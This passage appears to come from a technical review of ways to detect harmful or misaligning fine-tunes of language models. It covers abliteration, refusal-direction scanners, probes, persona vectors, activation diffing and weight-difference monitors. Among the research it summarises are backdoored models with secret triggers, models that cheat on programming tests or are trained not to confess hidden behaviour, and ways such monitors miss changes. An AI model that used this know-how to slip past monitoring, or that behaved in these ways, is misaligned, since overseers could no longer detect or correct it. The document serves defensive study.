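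The two abliterated models differ because their makers used different procedures, both called abliteration. The Gemma model's maker found that the usual edit worked less well on that architecture and used a different edit instead.

The last model is the scanner's most serious failure. It complied almost every time, yet its separation between harmful and harmless prompts stayed above 4 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. Messenger suggests that the fine-tune may have changed only how the final layers turn activations into words, but did not verify this. The result is less surprising given the evidence that harm recognition often remains after refusals are lost, since separation largely measures recognition.

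The evidence that the second check catches the "rotates only" signature is weaker than it looks. Messenger counts the Gemma model as caught, but at the layer where the original Gemma's separation was largest, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The model fails the check only at other layers, where the cosine is lower. The 14 models also include no ordinary fine-tune for a harmless task, so nobody knows how often either check would falsely flag one.

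Messenger tested the cut-offs by setting them on 13 of the models, classifying the remaining one, and repeating this for each model in turn. The scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the category their labels implied. Always guessing "pass" would have been right for seven. With so few models, the 95% interval for the scanner's accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%. In two of the four errors, the scanner's rating was arguably better than the label. It rated a Mistral model critical that the developer had released as a standard instruction-tuned model, but that model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. It also rated the abliterated Llama critical when the label implied only a warning. In the other two errors, the scanner passed the abliterated Gemma and the fine-tune with intact separation.

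Across the 14 models, separation had a correlation of −0.546 with compliance, accounting for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker (−0.42) and not statistically significant. Compliance was also hard to measure. Messenger searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases, which may be why the original Llama 3.1 appeared to comply with more than half of the requests.

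With only sixteen pairs of prompts, the separation depends heavily on which pairs the tester picks. Messenger recalculated it 1,000 times for each model on random resamples of the pairs. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, more than the distance from 0 to the warning level. One small Llama model had a measured separation of 8.37, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Both base models had measured separations slightly below their intervals.

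Messenger concludes from the low scores that the base models never learned to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Other evidence contradicts this. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

AUROC = Φ(separation / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A separation of 0.69 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, but Lee and colleagues trained probes on the same Llama base model and got at least 0.915. A trained probe can give less weight to activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while the difference between two averages cannot. So a low separation may mean only that the scanner found a poor direction, and it is not proof that harm recognition is missing.

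### Shifts that leave the separation unchanged

The scanner would also miss a shift in which all the scores move together, as Lee and colleagues found with their probes. In the earlier example, harmful requests averaged 6 and harmless ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with its cut-off halfway between, at 4, would catch about 98% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning lowered every score by 3, the averages would be 3 and −1. They would still be four standard deviations apart along the same direction, so both of Messenger's checks would show no change. But the harmful average would now be below the cut-off, and the monitor would classify about 84% of harmful requests as harmless.

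In tests by Lee and colleagues, the original cut-off was less accurate the further the average score had moved (rank correlation −0.80). A tester who has the original model can measure this shift by running the same prompts through both models and comparing their average scores.

Harmless updates can also disrupt a probe, so a probe's failure is not evidence that a model has lost its reluctance to cause harm. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two original models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of routine update. These included several forms of quantization, as well as LoRA fine-tunes for following instructions, refusing, and removing personal data from text. None was meant to make the models more harmful. A probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 2% of the tests after quantization, 43% of those after LoRA, and 54% of those after LoRA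 on a quantized model.

The damage depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Drops of that size occurred in 57% of the tests for a probe that detects personal information, 36% for one that detects harmful requests, and 8% for one that distinguishes unsafe requests from harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Even a small drop in AUROC can matter in practice. The harmful-request probe's AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

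In most cases the information was still in the model but encoded differently. When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of their lost performance. Realigning the updated model's activations with the original's, which needs no labelled examples, repaired all 111 failures Duan tried it on. A company that monitors a model with probes should therefore recheck them after every fine-tune, whatever its purpose.

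*RefusalGuard* tracks the refusal directions themselves. It measures how far a fine-tuned model's refusal directions have turned from the original's. With one direction in each model, this measure is

drift = 1 − |cosine similarity|.

If the original direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the new one is (1, 0), the cosine between them is 0.6, so the drift is 0.4. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on ten harmful examples, drift and harmful compliance rose together, and harmful requests produced weaker activations along the original directions. But almost any measure of change would rise along with compliance during a single fine-tune. Drift would be a useful warning sign only if harmless fine-tunes caused clearly less of it.

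### Persona directions and features

Signals about refusal are likely to miss much of emergent misalignment, because it can leave refusals almost intact. One alternative is persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 to monitor a model's character traits. They compute the vector for a trait, such as malice, by taking the model's average activation on answers that show the trait and subtracting its average on answers that don't. They also used the vectors to screen training data before fine-tuning.

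Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how well such a direction tracks behaviour in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. They built the direction from misaligned and aligned answers. To see which way fine-tuning had moved the model, they ran a fixed set of prompts through it before and after, and compared the average change in activations with this direction.

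The same 6,000 examples of insecure code affected the model differently depending on the training method. After LoRA fine-tuning, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations had moved towards the persona, with a cosine of 0.17 for the smallest LoRA. After full fine-tuning, only 0.3% were misaligned, and the activations had moved slightly away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.10. Here the activation shift matched the behaviour, whereas someone inspecting only the training data would have had the same concern about both models.

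The direction also affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt added it to a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first, and 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But deleting a misaligned model's own persona direction reduced its misaligned answers only from 21% to 10%. About half of the misalignment did not depend on that direction, so a monitor that reads only that direction could miss much of it.

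Using the signal to push the model away from the persona during training backfired in one case. During full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the push raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held in three training runs. Pushing along random directions did not raise the share. One possible reason is that the weights compensate for the push during training and overshoot once it stops. Chen and colleagues do the opposite. To prevent a trait, they push the model towards it during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to move that way. All of Drake and Eberstadt's results come from one model family, and some rest on a single training run.

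Wang and colleagues found a similar signal in GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature, using a sparse autoencoder instead of a chosen contrast between answers. The feature's average activity rose more in every misaligned fine-tuned model they examined than in any aligned one. Measuring some of the most relevant features on a single prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart. This separation is partly circular, because they chose the features for their activity in misaligned models.

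The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The same test had missed the deceptive model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, but the feature was more active in that model too. The rise with 5% bad data could be a false alarm, or an early warning of misconduct that appears only on prompts like the bad examples. Wang and colleagues did not establish which.

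A single feature covers only some kinds of misconduct. Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Adding a feature related to satire did increase falsehoods. Models trained on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement, and those trained on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm. A monitor would need to track many features, including some nobody has yet linked to harm.

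Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing a model before and after one short, narrow fine-tune. But when they repeated the first step of the search using the training examples instead of those prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity rose most. Someone who did not know about the misalignment might have noticed them by reading what those 100 features respond to. The method needs the original model and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model's activations, which few outside testers have.

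### Activation differences on unrelated text

Persona signals need some idea of what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, assume that the tester knows nothing about the fine-tune but has the original model. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

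δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

Although the passages are unrelated to the fine-tune, δ reflects the subject of the training data. Minder and colleagues converted δ into the words it most promotes. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a magnified δ to this model's activations while it wrote. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

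The researchers gave these results to an AI agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tune for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on the details. The first gave a largely correct and specific description for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

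The agent could earn a passing grade on an emergently misaligned model by naming the subject of its fine-tune, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. Only six of the 33 models were emergently misaligned. Twenty had learned false facts, and six more played a word-guessing game. From the activation differences alone, the agent reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. None of the 33 had been deliberately trained to stop refusing. The harmful examples used for such training usually cover many subjects, so δ might not point to any single subject.

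The traces also fade when the training data is more varied. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every example concerns baking, the model can fit the examples slightly better by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models then fit the training data worse, and two fit general text better. Mixing in one ordinary passage for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents on average no longer identified even the broad aim. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so the method is likely to miss a small amount of harmful data in a large, varied dataset.

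The tester may not need the exact original model. For fine-tunes that taught false facts, five on each of two models, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the base version, from before any chat training, instead of the original.

### Directions in the weight change

A tester who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can also study the difference between them, without choosing any text. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) split this difference into the same kind of one-directional pieces that Lee and colleagues deleted to restore refusals, and keep the 20 largest from each of two matrices per layer. While the model runs, a monitor records the cosine similarity between the activations and each piece's direction, and flags any prompt that produces a value outside the range seen so far.

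The false positive rate of such a monitor falls as it sees more prompts. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of producing the highest value so far in any one direction, and the same chance of producing the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this limit drops to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The real rate can be lower because the directions overlap in what they respond to.

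Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in ordinary prompts. On three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that subject.

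This method suits backdoors because their triggers are rare. A model that has simply stopped refusing has no trigger, and it behaves differently on every harmful request. If such requests are part of ordinary traffic, they widen the monitor's normal range and stop raising alarms. The same happens to a backdoor trigger once the monitor has seen it. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test models whose only change was the loss of refusal.

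A tester with the original weights could detect plain abliteration more simply, without running the model. Abliteration removes the refusal direction from everything each matrix writes, so the original and edited matrices differ only along that direction. Fine-tuning, or an edit found by optimisation, need not leave as clear a trace. Lee and colleagues' check for unusual patterns in the sizes of the pieces missed most of the cases it was meant to catch.

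The directions can also help an auditor who doesn't suspect anything in particular. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. The descriptions mentioned refusals for about 5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and 1.6% in an older OLMo model, so the method can detect that post-training taught a model to refuse. But it misses some other content, since 2% to 4% of the OLMo model's training examples concerned politics and none of its directions did. A subject can appear in the training data without changing the model much, though, and a description of a direction does not show what the model will do.

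Detection is unreliable without the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Internal tools against behavioural ones

Agents with access to a model's internals have not consistently outperformed agents that only test its behaviour. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, how useful internal tools were depended on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour. Some models had learned it from invented documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. Models were also trained not to confess the behaviour, with either a weaker or a stronger form of training.

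With the weaker form, internal tools raised the agent's average success on the document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% and made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger form, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A purely behavioural method, having the model continue ordinary text, reached 86.6% on the document-trained models with the weaker form.

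Correct evidence from inside the model sometimes didn't help the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. When another tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it did not have. The agent's overall success rate with that tool was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

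One clear success involved a document-trained model that was subtly hostile to AI regulation. The agent found this hostility in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model, but in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, because it saw features about regulation and asked about specific laws. However, two behavioural tools raised the number to 15.

These results look much worse for internal methods than those of Minder and colleagues, but the two studies set different tasks. Minder and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its original, while Sheshadri and colleagues tested internal tools on the fine-tuned model alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also mixed ordinary conversations into half of the data for their conversation-trained models, which would probably weaken traces in the activations. Minder and colleagues' chat-only agents could not prompt the model to continue ordinary text, so their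 39% success rate probably understates what behavioural methods can do.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of comparing a pair of models. One has a language model describe how the two models' outputs differ, and the other looks for differences in sparse-autoencoder features. The output-based method performed about as well and typically found more abstract differences in behaviour. It also needs no access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models could use it.
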